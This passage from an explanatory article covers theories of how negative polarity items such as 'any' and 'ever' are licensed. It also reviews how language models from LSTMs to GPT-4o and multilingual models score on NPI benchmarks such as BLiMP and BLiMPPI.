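Anastasia Giannakidou's 1998 book *Polarity Sensitivity as (Non)Veridical Dependency* bases licensing on a different property, nonveridicality. Let F be an expression that combines with a statement p. F is veridical if F(p) entails p, and nonveridical otherwise. "Ann knows that Bill left" entails that Bill left, so "Ann knows that" is veridical. "Ann doubts that Bill left" does not entail it, so "Ann doubts that" is nonveridical, and "doubt" licenses NPIs. "Not" belongs to a subset of the nonveridical expressions, the antiveridical ones, for which F(p) entails that p is false. The account easily covers questions, since a person who asks "Did she call?" has not asserted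 that she called.

"Believe" requires a change to the definition of veridicality, because "Ann believes that Bill left" doesn't entail that Bill left, yet "*Ann believes that Bill ever left" is unacceptable. Giannakidou therefore defines veridicality relative to a person. The first sentence entails that Bill left according to Ann, so "believe" is veridical with respect to her. For "every", the corresponding test is whether the sentence requires something of the relevant kind to exist. On Giannakidou's account, "Every student who ate any fish left" can be true even if no student ate fish.

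The nonveridicality theory has trouble with "only". "Only Ann saw anything" entails that Ann saw something, and "Exactly two robots saw anything" entails that two robots did. Both sentences are acceptable, although neither environment is nonveridical on Barker's reading of the theory. Von Fintel's version of downward entailment handles "only" but does not directly cover questions, so the two accounts fail on different sentences.

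Nonveridicality is also a very broad property. "Hope" is nonveridical, since a person can hope that Bill left without believing it, yet Barker marks "*Ann hopes Bill ever left" as unacceptable. The example is consistent with the claim that English NPIs occur only in nonveridical environments, but that claim doesn't explain why "hope" fails to license "ever" here.

### Widening the domain

Neither property explains why "any" is restricted in this way. In 1993, Nirit Kadmon and Fred Landman proposed that "any" widens the domain, the set of things under consideration, and that speakers may use it only where the widening makes the claim stronger. A speaker who says "I don't have potatoes" may be ignoring a few old ones at the back of the cupboard, but "I don't have ANY potatoes" covers those as well.

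Suppose that D is the set of decent potatoes and D⁺ is the larger set that includes the old ones.

- "I have a potato in D" entails "I have a potato in D⁺", so widening weakens the positive claim.
- "I don't have a potato in D⁺" entails "I don't have a potato in D", so widening strengthens the negative claim.

In the negative case, the inference runs from the larger set to the smaller, as the definition of downward entailment requires. Kadmon and Landman thus derive Ladusaw's condition from what speakers use "any" to do.

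Manfred Krifka replied that in some uses "any" has nothing to widen. "This sequence doesn't have any prime numbers in it" is acceptable, though there are no borderline prime numbers. Horn added that some NPIs, such as "yet", don't strengthen the statement. "Ann hasn't recovered yet" is no stronger than "Ann hasn't recovered". Giannakidou objected more broadly that a significant number of NPIs have no scalar meaning, and that widening doesn't correctly predict where NPIs occur in nonveridical environments.

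### Alternatives that a listener must exclude

Krifka's own account, from 1995, relies on a habit of conversation and needs no actual widening. If somebody says "Ann ate two hot dogs", a listener will usually conclude that she did not eat three, because the speaker would otherwise have made the stronger claim. Krifka proposed that "any" always brings to mind narrower alternatives, and that a listener must exclude every alternative that would have made a stronger claim. Gennaro Chierchia's 2013 book *Logic in Grammar* develops the idea with a silent word in the sentence's structure that means roughly "only".

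A world with just two books, *Emma* and *Dracula*, is enough to show how this works. Let e stand for "Sam bought *Emma*" and d for "Sam bought *Dracula*". The sentence "*Sam bought any book" then means e ∨ d, where ∨ is "or". Its alternatives come from the two smaller domains, which contain one book each:

1. The alternatives are e and d.
2. Each is stronger than e ∨ d, so the silent "only" excludes both, adding ¬e and ¬d.
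3. The result is (e ∨ d) ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬d. Sam bought one of the two books, and did not buy *Emma*, and did not buy *Dracula*.

No situation makes this true:

| What Sam bought | e ∨ d | ¬e | ¬d | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only *Emma* | true | false | true | false |
| only *Dracula* | true | true | false | false |
| both | true | false | false | false |
| neither | false | true | true | false |

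The negated sentence "Sam didn't buy any book" means ¬(e ∨ d). Its alternatives are ¬e (Sam didn't buy *Emma*) and ¬d (Sam didn't buy *Dracula*). The sentence entails both, so the listener has no stronger alternative to exclude, and the sentence keeps its ordinary meaning.

"Sam bought a book" avoids the contradiction because listeners consider its alternatives only when the conversation calls for it. With polarity items, considering the alternatives is obligatory. Vlachou's (2014) review of Chierchia's book, *25.2210, Review*, presents this as his main distinction between "any" and "some" or "a". Chierchia also uses the account to explain intervention, in which a word such as "every" can block an NPI that follows "not".

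*On Being Trivial* (Chierchia, 2019) explores a version in which "any" means something like "even one". "Even" signals that a claim is less likely than its alternatives. But if there are at least two slices of pizza left, there is at least one, so "at least one" cannot be the less likely of the two. "*There is any pizza left" therefore requires something impossible. Negation reverses the order, because if there isn't even one slice left, there aren't two. Word histories lend this version some support, since "any" descends from a word for "one" and the Hindi NPI "ek bhii" combines the words for "one" and "even".

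All of this invites an obvious objection. People contradict themselves all the time without sounding ungrammatical. Asked whether John is smart, somebody may reply "He is and he isn't", whereas "*There is any pizza left" sounds as wrong as a mistake in agreement. Jon Gajewski suggested in 2002 that the difference lies in whether the contradiction depends on particular content words, such as nouns, adjectives and ordinary verbs. To test a sentence, replace each occurrence of a content word with a different variable:

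- "He is smart and he isn't smart" becomes P(x) ∧ ¬P′(x), which is consistent if P and P′ differ.
- "*There is any pizza left" stays contradictory whatever one puts in place of "pizza" and "left".

A listener can make sense of the reply about John by taking "smart" in two ways, perhaps as good at his job but bad with people. Reinterpreting "pizza" doesn't make the other sentence acceptable.

A more technical difficulty concerns "or". Panizza and Chierchia, in *Just exhaustification*, note that the classical definition of "only" produces the same contradiction when the alternatives to a disjunction include each of its parts. Yet "John is only second or third year" is a normal thing to say about a student. Panizza and Chierchia call it unprincipled to declare that the parts do not count as alternatives, and those alternatives are needed to explain free choice. Excluding only alternatives that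 can all be false together while the sentence is true would allow the sentence about John. Applied to the two books, however, that rule would also remove the contradiction that explained why speakers reject "*Sam bought any book". A defender of the account therefore needs a reason why "any" follows a stricter rule than "or".

The silent "only" is attractive partly because it may also account for "You may take any card". *Number in NPI Licensing* (Crnič 2021) describes such sentences as a challenge because "may" is not downward entailing. On one approach, "any" must still appear in a Strawson downward-entailing environment, but the silent exclusion of alternatives creates that environment. If this works, free-choice "any" and the NPI "any" could be the same word.

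### Marking scope

Barker suggests that NPIs exist at least partly to signal narrow scope. "If a relative of mine dies, I'll inherit a fortune" can be about one particular relative, in which case "a relative" has wide scope, or about any relative at all, in which case it has narrow scope. Replacing "a relative" with "any relative" leaves only the narrow-scope reading.

Signaling narrow scope is useful only if narrow scope makes a difference. In "Someone left", "someone" has nothing to take scope under. "Every woman read a book" has two readings, but the wide one (a single book that every woman read) entails the narrow one (each read some book or other). Barker hypothesizes that an NPI is acceptable only where the wide reading does not entail the narrow one.

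| Sentence | Wide reading | Does it entail the narrow reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Sam didn't buy any book. | There is a book that Sam didn't buy. | no |
| *Every woman read any book. | There is a book that every woman read. | yes |
| Only Ann saw anything. | There is a thing that only Ann saw. | no |
| Exactly two robots saw anything. | There is a thing that exactly two robots saw. | no |

In the last case a third robot may have seen something else, so it does not follow that exactly two robots saw something. The condition thus covers "only", "exactly" and "most" without a special notion of entailment. It also rules out every upward-entailing environment, including "zero or more". Barker still needs an extra requirement for "exactly 4,000", which passes his test although "ever" sounds odd there. He also sets aside NPIs that are not indefinites, such as "need" in "You need not respond". He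 considers his proposal compatible with the others, since an NPI could both mark scope and strengthen a claim.

### Weak and strong NPIs

The accounts so far treat "any" and "ever" as typical, but "few students" licenses "ever" and not "lift a finger". Frans Zwarts, a Dutch linguist, explained such differences in 1998 by ranking negative expressions according to how many of the logical laws of negation they obey. Write f for the expression and A and B for what it combines with, for instance "sing" and "dance":

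| Class | Condition | "few students" | "nobody" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downward entailing | f(A or B) → f(A) and f(B) | yes | yes | yes |
| Anti-additive | f(A or B) ↔ f(A) and f(B) | no | yes | yes |
| Antimorphic | anti-additive, and f(A and B) ↔ f(A) or f(B) | no | no | yes |

The arrow → means "entails", and ↔ means that the entailment holds in both directions. If few students sing or dance, then few sing and few dance, so "few" meets the condition for downward entailment. The reverse entailment does not hold if, for example, "few" means at most five, four students sing, and four others dance. Few sing and few dance, but eight students sing or dance.

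"Nobody" is anti-additive, because if nobody sings and nobody dances, nobody sings or dances. It doesn't meet the extra condition for antimorphic expressions, because if Kim only sings and Lee only dances, nobody does both, yet somebody sings and somebody dances. "Not" does meet that condition. If Sam does not both sing and dance, he doesn't sing or he doesn't dance.

NPIs differ in which of these degrees of strength they need. "Any" and "ever" are weak NPIs, which need only a downward-entailing expression. Strong NPIs need an anti-additive one. Vlachou lists "in weeks" and "until" among the English strong NPIs, as in "Nobody has seen her in weeks". Szabolcsi gives Dutch examples for each level. "Hoeven" ("need") needs only a downward-entailing expression, while "ook maar", a counterpart of "any", needs an anti-additive one. "Mals" (literally "tender") and "pluis" ("plush") need an antimorphic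 expression such as "not".

The hierarchy explains a contrast in *Polarity and granularity properties of some polarity items and minimizers* (Goncharov and Wolf, 2021). "Nobody gave a red cent to the beggar" has the idiomatic meaning, but if "less than five people" replaces "nobody", the sentence can only be about an actual red coin. Other examples in the paper fit Zwarts's hierarchy less well. The phrase that "every" introduces is anti-additive, since "Everyone who sings or dances is kind" is equivalent to "Everyone who sings is kind and everyone who dances is kind". Yet "Everybody who gave a red cent to the beggar is kind" lacks the idiomatic reading, and so does the corresponding conditional.

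If its presuppositions hold, "Only Sam sang or danced" is equivalent to "Only Sam sang and only Sam danced", so "only" is anti-additive in von Fintel's weaker sense. It should then license strong NPIs, but "*Only Sam has seen her in weeks" is unacceptable. Gajewski (2011) concludes that presuppositions matter for licensing strong NPIs but not weak ones. "Only Sam has seen her" presupposes that Sam has seen her, and that positive component is enough to rule out "in weeks".

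### Do people's inferences predict their judgments?

If licensing depends on entailment, people who disagree about an inference should also disagree about whether the NPI is acceptable. Emmanuel Chemla, Vincent Homer and Daniel Rothschild tested this in 2011, and Chemla describes the design in his 2014 slides, *Logic in Grammar*. The sentences were about aliens who had arrived on Earth, which kept participants from relying on what they knew about the world. The study had two groups of 24 people, and each person made roughly 250 judgments on a continuous scale.

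In one task, participants rated how natural a sentence was with and without the French NPI "le moindre" (roughly "the slightest"). The slides give one pair in English as "Each alien who has any talent for music is fat" and the same sentence without "any". In another task, participants judged inferences, such as whether "Each alien who has tasted salmon is hairy" supports "Each alien who has tasted smoked salmon is hairy". They also judged the reverse inference. The sentences used seven or eight environments per group, with quantifiers such as "no", "each", "at most" and "exactly".

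| Judgments used to predict NPI ratings | Share of variation explained (mean r²) |
|---|---|
| downward inferences | 28% |
| upward inferences | 23% |
| both together | 45% |

The difference between 28% and 23% was not statistically significant, but using both kinds of judgment was clearly better than using either alone. An NPI was most acceptable when a participant perceived its environment as downward entailing and not upward entailing. This fits Ladusaw's original condition less well than it fits the proposals that add a ban on upward-entailing environments.

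The experimenters then compared each participant's NPI ratings with their own inferences and with those of every other participant. A person's own inferences predicted their ratings better in more than 59% of the comparisons on average, against the 50% expected by chance. The advantage is modest but statistically significant. It suggests that licensing depends on the entailments a speaker perceives, whether or not they are logically valid. "Most" may license NPIs because people tend to accept invalid downward inferences with it.

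Participants also judged a third kind of inference, such as whether "several" suggests "not all". Krifka and Chierchia connect NPIs to the reasoning behind such inferences, but the experimenters found no evidence that this reasoning explained the link between NPIs and entailment.

A correlation doesn't show which judgment affects the other. Szabolcsi, Bott and McElree ran three experiments to see whether an NPI helps people recognize a valid downward inference, and found no benefit. In *The influence of polarity items on inferential judgments*, Denić, Homer and colleagues (2021) looked at harder cases, such as whether "Exactly 12 aliens saw birds" supports "Exactly 12 aliens saw doves". They varied whether "any" or "some" stood before "birds", and found that the polarity items did change people's judgments.

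The result was odder for double negatives such as "Every alien who did not see any birds is hairy". "Every" and "not" each reverse the inference, so the environment as a whole is upward entailing. "Any" is still acceptable, presumably because the smaller phrase "did not see any birds" is downward entailing. Yet Chemla reports that adding "any" made people more willing to accept invalid downward inferences from the whole sentence, as if "any" concerned more than the phrase around it.

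### What a learner has to acquire

Each account implies a different division between what a learner must find out about "any" and what follows from the rest of the language.

| Account | What the learner must know about the licensor | What the learner must know about "any" |
|---|---|---|
| Downward entailment | which inferences it supports, and for "only" what it presupposes | that it needs a downward-entailing environment |
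| Nonveridicality | whether it commits someone to the truth of the statement | that it needs a nonveridical environment |
| Widening | which inferences it supports | that it widens the domain and must strengthen the claim |
| Excluded alternatives | its ordinary meaning | that its narrower alternatives are obligatory |
| Scope marking | how it interacts with the scope of indefinites | that it takes narrow scope |

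Denić and colleagues also mention the possibility that licensing is a purely grammatical dependency, like subject-verb agreement. The learner would then need to know which words carry the right grammatical feature, but would not have to work out any inferences.

New words would distinguish these possibilities. If English acquired a quantifier "blick", meaning "fewer than seven", a learner who understood it and relied on downward entailment should accept "Blick students ever called" without having seen "ever" after "blick". A learner who relied on a grammatical feature would need evidence that "blick" has that feature. A new word for "only" would likewise distinguish Strawson entailment from nonveridicality, because Strawson entailment predicts that "ever" is acceptable after it and nonveridicality does not.

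Some evidence for excluded alternatives comes from children. Vlachou finds Chierchia's discussion of acquisition too brief, but notes that his proposal fits with studies that trace children's trouble with implicatures to difficulty in finding the alternatives. A child who could not yet call up the narrower alternatives to "any" would find no contradiction in "*Sam bought any book".

Zwarts's hierarchy adds a separate learning task for every NPI. "Ever" and "a red cent" both occur after "nobody", but knowing this does not tell a learner which of them can follow "fewer than five people". Hearing "ever" there would show that it can. For "a red cent", the learner would have to rely on never hearing it there, and the idiom is rare enough that its absence could easily be an accident.

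## Why are models tested on these words, and how well do they score?

A language model learns about NPIs much as a child does. Its training text contains sentences with "ever" but doesn't mark where "ever" would be wrong. If the model still gives "ever" a low probability in those places, it must have learned something about licensing from the examples alone.

NPIs are a good test because their acceptability depends on both meaning and structure, while many other tests involve only one of these. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb has to agree with "keys", not "cabinet", and a model could get this right without representing what the sentence is about. With "ever", a model has to distinguish "few" from "many" and "doubt" from "believe", and also detect whether the licensor is in the right place. Güven and colleagues point to experiments in German and Turkish in which people responded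 to an unlicensed NPI more as they do to a grammatical error than as they do to an out-of-place word. They also cite evidence that 11- and 12-year-olds do not yet understand NPIs as adults do.

The other reasons are practical. An experimenter can look at the probability of a single short word. Minimal pairs are easy to build, often by deleting a "not". The licensor can also be any distance from the word it licenses. In "No woman who struggles with the condition of lactose intolerance ever drinks milk", nine words separate "no" from "ever", and a model that used only the last few words would have no basis for predicting "ever".

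### Four versions of one sentence

Jumelet and Hupkes tested an LSTM with two layers of 650 units each. They made three more versions of each sentence they had selected from Google Books. To remove the licensor, they deleted "not" or "never" or changed "nobody" to "everybody". They also replaced "any" with "some", "anything" with "something", and so on. They left out "anymore" because it has no counterpart with "some".

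| | With "not" | Without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "any" | Bill did not buy any books | *Bill did buy any books |
| "some" | Bill did not buy some books | Bill did buy some books |

They expected "any" to score better with "not" than without it, and "some" to score better without "not". They also expected "any" to score better than "some" in the negative sentence and worse in the positive one. They checked each prediction with both measures, perplexity and the probability of "any" or "some" alone.

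Three of the four predictions held on both measures. The most informative comparison is between "any" and "some" in the positive sentence, because the words before them are identical. "Any" scored better than "some" there in only 17.3% of cases by perplexity and 19.1% by probability, although it usually scored better when "not" was present. The LSTM's output therefore depended on the licensor, not just on other words that often accompany "any".

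The two measures gave opposite results for "some". "Bill did not buy some" usually had lower perplexity than "Bill did buy some", contrary to the prediction. But the word "some" itself was more probable in the positive version about 70% of the time, as predicted.

An example with invented numbers shows how both results can be true:

| Words up to "some" | Surprisal of each word, in bits | Average | Perplexity |
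|---|---|---|---|
| Bill did not buy some | 6, 4, 2, 6, 6 | 4.8 | 28 |
| Bill did buy some | 6, 4, 9, 4 | 5.75 | 54 |

"Some" is easier to predict in the positive sentence than in the negative one, with a surprisal of 4 bits rather than 6. But "buy" is hard to predict straight after "did", because English speakers say "did buy" only for emphasis. Perplexity is calculated from every word, and here the difficulty of predicting "buy" outweighs the advantage at "some", so the positive sentence has the higher perplexity.

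Jumelet and Hupkes confirmed that deleting the negation usually raised perplexity by itself. When they left "any" and "some" out of the calculation, the original negative wording still had the lower perplexity in 92.7% of cases. The sentences came from books whose writers had meant to deny something, so deleting the negation often left an unlikely string of words. This matters for any test that deletes a negation from a natural sentence and then scores the whole sentence.

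The probabilities in the original and altered sentences also became less distinct as the number of words between the licensor and the NPI grew. Since most distances in the corpus are short, the averages mostly describe easy cases. Jumelet and Hupkes suggest that long distances may be harder partly because they are rarer. They had no human judgments, so they could not check whether people's preferences weaken in the same way.

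### One model, five methods

In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) tested how much a result depends on the method by applying five methods to the same model and the same kind of sentences. They generated 136,000 sentences from templates, using "any" and "ever" in nine environments, including negation, "only", conditionals, superlatives and two kinds of questions.

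For each environment except simple questions, they varied whether the sentence contained a licensor or a non-licensing substitute, whether it contained an NPI or a substitute, and whether the NPI or its substitute was inside the licensor's scope. Two options for each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sentences. The set below is modeled on one of theirs, with shorter sentences. "That" replaces the licensor "whether", and "often" replaces the NPI "ever".

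| Licensor present | NPI present | Inside the scope | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The boys wonder whether the doctors ever called. |
| yes | yes | no | *The boys ever wonder whether the doctors called. |
| yes | no | yes | The boys wonder whether the doctors often called. |
| yes | no | no | The boys often wonder whether the doctors called. |
| no | yes | yes | *The boys say that the doctors ever called. |
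| no | yes | no | *The boys ever say that the doctors called. |
| no | no | yes | The boys say that the doctors often called. |
| no | no | no | The boys often say that the doctors called. |

Five pairs of sentences in this set differ in just one of the three features and also in acceptability. Three contrast "ever" with "often", one contrasts a licensor with its substitute, and one contrasts two positions of "ever". The last two pairs are more demanding, because a program that rejected every sentence containing "ever" would get the first three right but fail these two.

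The five methods were:

1. **Acceptability classification.** The team trained a classifier on top of BERT to label single sentences as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. **Absolute comparison.** The same classifier labeled both sentences of a minimal pair, and the pair counted as correct only if both labels were right.
3. **Gradient comparison.** The pair counted as correct if the classifier merely gave the acceptable sentence the higher score.
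4. **Cloze test.** The team hid the one word that differed between two sentences and compared the probabilities BERT gave to the two candidates. This method needs no classifier.
5. **Probing.** A small classifier predicted from BERT's vectors whether a sentence contained a licensor, whether it contained an NPI, and whether the NPI or its substitute was inside the scope.

The absolute and gradient comparisons use the same output but can give very different results. Suppose the classifier gives "The boys wonder whether the doctors ever called" a 90% chance of being acceptable and "*The boys say that the doctors ever called" a 70% chance. The classifier passes the gradient comparison because it gives the first sentence a higher chance, but it fails the absolute comparison because it labels both sentences acceptable.

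BERT was nearly perfect on every type of pair in almost every environment by the gradient comparison. It was nearly perfect only on the "ever"/"often" pairs by the absolute comparison, and did worse on pairs that differed in the licensor or the scope. A simple baseline that ignored word order was also nearly perfect on the "ever"/"often" pairs, which suggests that they are a weak test of licensing.

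Results on the cloze test were more uneven. When the hidden word was the NPI or its substitute, accuracy was between 76% and 93% in every environment. When the hidden word was the licensor or its substitute, accuracy was high for conditionals, "only" and sentential negation but low for superlatives and for quantifiers such as "every". The cloze test could not measure scope, because the two sentences of a scope pair contain the same words in a different order.

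The probes detected licensors almost perfectly but were inconsistent at detecting scope, a difference the gradient comparison had not shown. The licensor result is less impressive than it sounds, since the baseline without word order did just as well.

The single-sentence classifier's score depended heavily on its training data. Warstadt and colleagues scored it with a correlation coefficient, on which 1 means perfect agreement with the correct labels and 0 means no relationship. When trained on sentences from the environment it was tested on, the classifier scored 1. When trained only on the other eight, it scored above 0.9 on conditionals and sentential negation but 0.58 on simple questions.

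Judged only by the gradient comparison, BERT seems to have almost completely mastered NPI licensing, but the absolute comparison and the probes each show clear gaps. Warstadt and colleagues recommend using several methods together, because a generally good score on an easy measure may hide differences that a harder one would reveal.

The stricter standard may not be the fairer one. The team had 20 people rate each of 500 sentences, and converted the ratings to "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The individual ratings matched the intended labels only 82.8% of the time. Agreement was lower for "any" (78.3%) than for "ever" (87.3%), probably because people often found a free-choice reading of "any" that the team had not intended. In conditionals, most raters accepted 37.5% of the sentences that were meant to be unacceptable. A classifier that finds such sentences partly acceptable may be closer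 to English speakers' judgments than one that rejects them outright.

### Removing "not" and misplacing it

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) turned the comparison of minimal pairs into a standard benchmark of English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and seven of the sets concern NPIs. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The sentences in a pair are equally long and use nearly the same words, so the scores need no correction for length.

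Two of the sets involve sentential negation. In one, the unacceptable sentence lacks the licensor. "Those banks had not ever lied" is acceptable, but "*Those banks had really ever lied" is not. In the other, both sentences contain "not", but in the unacceptable one it is in the wrong place:

- *Those turtles that are not boring April could ever break those couches.
- Those turtles that are boring April could not ever break those couches.

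In the starred sentence, "not" is inside a clause that describes the turtles and does not c-command "ever".

Warstadt and colleagues tested four models. The simplest was a 5-gram model, which estimates each word's probability by counting how often it follows the previous four words. The others were an LSTM, the newer Transformer-XL, and GPT-2. The human figures in the table are for individual judgments, and guessing would score 50%.

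| Pair (unacceptable version starred) | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not ever" / *"really ever" | 93 | 100 | 99 | 89 | 93 |
| "not" in the main clause / *in the clause about the turtles | 45 | 23 | 53 | 95 | 81 |
| Only Bill / *Even Bill would ever complain | 57 | 93 | 80 | 100 | 92 |
| "only" before the whole subject / *inside a relative clause | 30 | 36 | 45 | 85 | 72 |
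| Should Monica / *Monica should ever grin | 1 | 2 | 1 | 67 | 98 |
| These trucks have often / *ever slowed | 47 | 54 | 61 | 55 | 83 |
| Many skateboards also / *ever roll | 47 | 54 | 48 | 62 | 98 |
| Average of the seven sets | 45.5 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 78.9 | 88.1 |

The first two rows show why removing a licensor and misplacing one are different tests. A model can pass the first test if it has learned that "not ever" is a common phrase and "really ever" is not, and even the 5-gram model got 93% of these pairs right. On the second, the LSTM scored far below chance, so it usually gave the higher probability to the sentence with the misplaced "not". GPT-2 scored 95% on the second test, compared with 81% for people.

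GPT-2 succeeded on some tests of "ever" but was close to chance on "*These trucks have ever slowed", which has no licensor. The scores of 1% and 2% on questions are so extreme that they probably have another cause. The three weaker models were trained on Wikipedia or newspapers, where questions are rare, so they may have assigned questions a low probability whatever word followed "Monica". Another limitation is that the NPI pairs all use "ever", as Güven and colleagues note.

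The benchmark also shows the risk of extrapolating. Warstadt and colleagues trained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on different amounts of text and found that the NPI scores hardly rose. They estimated that, if the trend continued, these two models would need well over 10²⁰ words or word fragments to match people on the hardest phenomena, including NPIs. But GPT-2 had come within ten points of people after training on about eight billion.

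### Asking a model for its judgment

Researchers can also show a chatbot both sentences and ask which is more acceptable. This is often the only option with commercial models whose makers do not reveal the probabilities. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explain-then-Process* with the first 50 pairs from many of the BLiMP sets. They showed the model each pair three times, changing which sentence came first, because a model might favor whichever sentence was labeled A.

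GPT-3.5 answered correctly on 70.7% of the pairs with the misplaced "not", and GPT-4o on 89.3%. They scored 91.3% and 99.3% on the pairs with the missing licensor. Both models date from before 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

GPT-2 scored 95% on the misplaced "not", higher than GPT-4o, a far more capable model. The comparison is rough because GPT-2's score covers all 1,000 pairs, but the difference in method matters more. GPT-2's score came directly from its probabilities, while GPT-4o had to compare two sentences and answer a question about them. A model can fail at this even if it would rarely write the unacceptable sentence itself.

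An answer from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how this can happen. The model was given the sentences "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and "*A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" and asked to reason step by step. It first paraphrased both, then wrote that both were grammatical because they contained "only" and "ever", and picked the wrong one as clearer. Scheinberg and colleagues suspect that the paraphrasing caused the error, since a paraphrase keeps the meaning but loses the position of "only" relative to "ever".

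The researchers then tried giving the model an explanation of the relevant rule, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows average accuracy on the two sets with a misplaced licensor, which is "not" in one set and "only" in the other.

| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| the question alone | 60.0 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| an instruction to reason step by step | 67.3 | 81.7 | 79.0 |
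| an explanation of the rule | 69.7 | 87.7 | 96.7 |
| both | 88.7 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

An explanation of an unrelated rule raised GPT-4o's score only slightly, to 74.3%, so the content of the explanation mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore write a rule that it did not apply unprompted. But the model that wrote the explanations had been given sample pairs from the same set, which showed exactly which contrast to cover. The 100% score shows that the model could follow a rule tailored to the test, which is easier than working out which rule applies.

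### Negative concord and a test in 33 languages

Almost all of this work was on English until October 2026, when Güven and colleagues published BLiMPPI, a set of 12,866 minimal pairs in 33 languages. Most of the sentences come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in many languages, all annotated for grammatical structure in the same way. A program located the NPI and its licensor in each sentence, then removed or replaced the licensor. Depending on the language, this meant deleting a word, changing the form of a verb, turning a question into a statement, or swapping one word for another, such as Swedish "få" ("few") for "några" ("some"). In Finnish and Lithuanian, where negation changes too much of the rest of the clause, the team kept the negation and replaced the NPI with a positive word.

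In 21 of the languages, the items work differently from English "any". The Polish for "Nobody came" is "Nikt nie przyszedł", literally "nobody not came". "Nikt" requires the negation "nie", and the two together express a single negation. Linguists call this negative concord, and words like "nikt" negative concord items. Güven and colleagues follow the linguist Martin Haspelmath in treating these items as a kind of NPI.

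Spanish has a less strict version. "Nadie bebe leche" ("Nobody drinks milk") doesn't need "no" because "nadie" comes before the verb. When the negative word follows the verb, "no" is required, so "No vi ningún resultado" ("I saw no result") is acceptable but "*Vi ningún resultado" is not. The team therefore had to track word order when it built the Spanish and Catalan pairs.

Negative concord items seldom occur in questions, conditionals or comparatives without negation. A learner of Polish can handle most cases with the rule that "nikt" goes with "nie", but a learner of English also has to learn the effects of "few", "only", "if" and other words. This should make the languages with negative concord easier for models. The simplest models did score higher in those languages, by about three or four points, but the average difference for the 12 large multilingual models was only 0.3 points.

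Those 12 models came from five families with publicly available weights and had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. For comparison, the team also tested 5-gram models and Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language.

| Model | Average accuracy over the languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.9 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 96.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 94.6 |
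| Qwen3, 32 billion | 90.9 |
| Aya, 32 billion | 89.0 |
| Goldfish, trained on 1 GB of text | 94.8 |
| Goldfish, trained on 100 MB | 86.5 |
| 5-gram | 63.2 |

All 12 multilingual models scored above 98% on English, but they averaged 77.7% on Icelandic, 83.1% on Norwegian Nynorsk and 84.3% on Slovak. Gemma and Apertus, whose developers had emphasized coverage of many languages, did best overall. The amount of text available in a language predicted scores much better for Llama, Qwen and Aya than for Gemma and Apertus. A small Goldfish model trained on enough text in one language could beat a far larger multilingual model, which suggests that exposure to the language matters more here than size.

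The averages give every language the same weight, however many pairs it has. Russian has 4,199 pairs, English 212, Hungarian 13 and Indonesian 6. One mistake in Indonesian lowers a model's score for that language by almost 17 percentage points, so the scores for the languages with the fewest pairs mean very little.

Güven and colleagues tested seven models, each trained on a single language with the equivalent of 20 million English words, repeated ten times. All seven scored well above chance, and in every language except Turkish the scores had leveled off by the fifth saved training stage. Models can evidently learn basic NPI licensing from a small amount of text, although the slow progress of older models on BLiMP had suggested otherwise. But the two benchmarks contain different sentences, and BLiMPPI has none like those with a misplaced "not", which the older models handled poorly.

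Turkish probably came last because of how the models split words into tokens. The "-ma-" in "duymadı" ("did not hear") is a negation, but the "-ma-" in "duymayı" ("hearing", as an object) is not. Goldfish splits both words after "duyma", so the same token is sometimes negative and sometimes not. The Goldfish model trained on 100 MB of Turkish scored 62.7%, although the one trained on 1 GB reached 93.2%.

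### What makes a pair difficult

The best predictor of failure was whether the 5-gram model also failed. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on pairs that the 5-gram model got right and 87.7% on pairs that it got wrong. The difference was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma model and 2.8 for the largest.

A 5-gram model can succeed when the telltale words are next to each other, as in "hardly ever". If larger models make more mistakes where such clues are missing, part of their success presumably comes from similar clues. The difference between the groups may understate their reliance on such clues, because the 5-gram model still picks the right sentence by luck about half the time when it has no useful clue. The "solvable" group must therefore include many pairs without any local clue.

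Accuracy also fell for every model as the number of tokens between the NPI and the licensor rose, although the effect was weaker in larger models. This is consistent with what Jumelet and Hupkes found in their LSTM eight years earlier.

Güven and colleagues also examined whether NPIs with many kinds of licensor are harder. They measured the variety with entropy:

H = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e)

Here p(e) is the share of an NPI's occurrences that are in environment e, and the sum runs over all environments. The entropy is 0 bits for an NPI that occurs only under sentential negation and 2 bits for one spread evenly across four environments. An earlier study of English found that models learn NPIs with few environments more easily. In BLiMPPI, this relationship was statistically significant only for the larger Goldfish models and the largest Gemma. It was reversed for several other models, perhaps because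 the NPIs with the most varied licensors are mainly English and Dutch, and those models were trained on a lot of text in these languages.

On 28 languages that BLiMPPI shares with an earlier benchmark of subject-verb agreement, six models averaged 89.7% on NPIs and 94.4% on agreement. The best models did about equally well on both, while the weakest were around ten points worse on NPIs. NPIs are much rarer than verbs that agree with a subject, so a model probably needs more text to learn them.

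### Pairs that native speakers rejected

Automatic edits sometimes fail to make a sentence unacceptable. Native speakers of 17 languages checked for this by reviewing samples of up to 30 pairs each. In 61 of 638 judgments (9.6%), they said the pair lacked the intended contrast. The rate was 30% for English, 27% for Hindi and 20% for German, but no more than 7% for any language with negative concord.

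These are not estimates for the whole benchmark, because a third of each full sample consisted of pairs on which the models had most strongly favored the supposedly wrong sentence, and faulty pairs are likely to be common among those. English also had only one reviewer.

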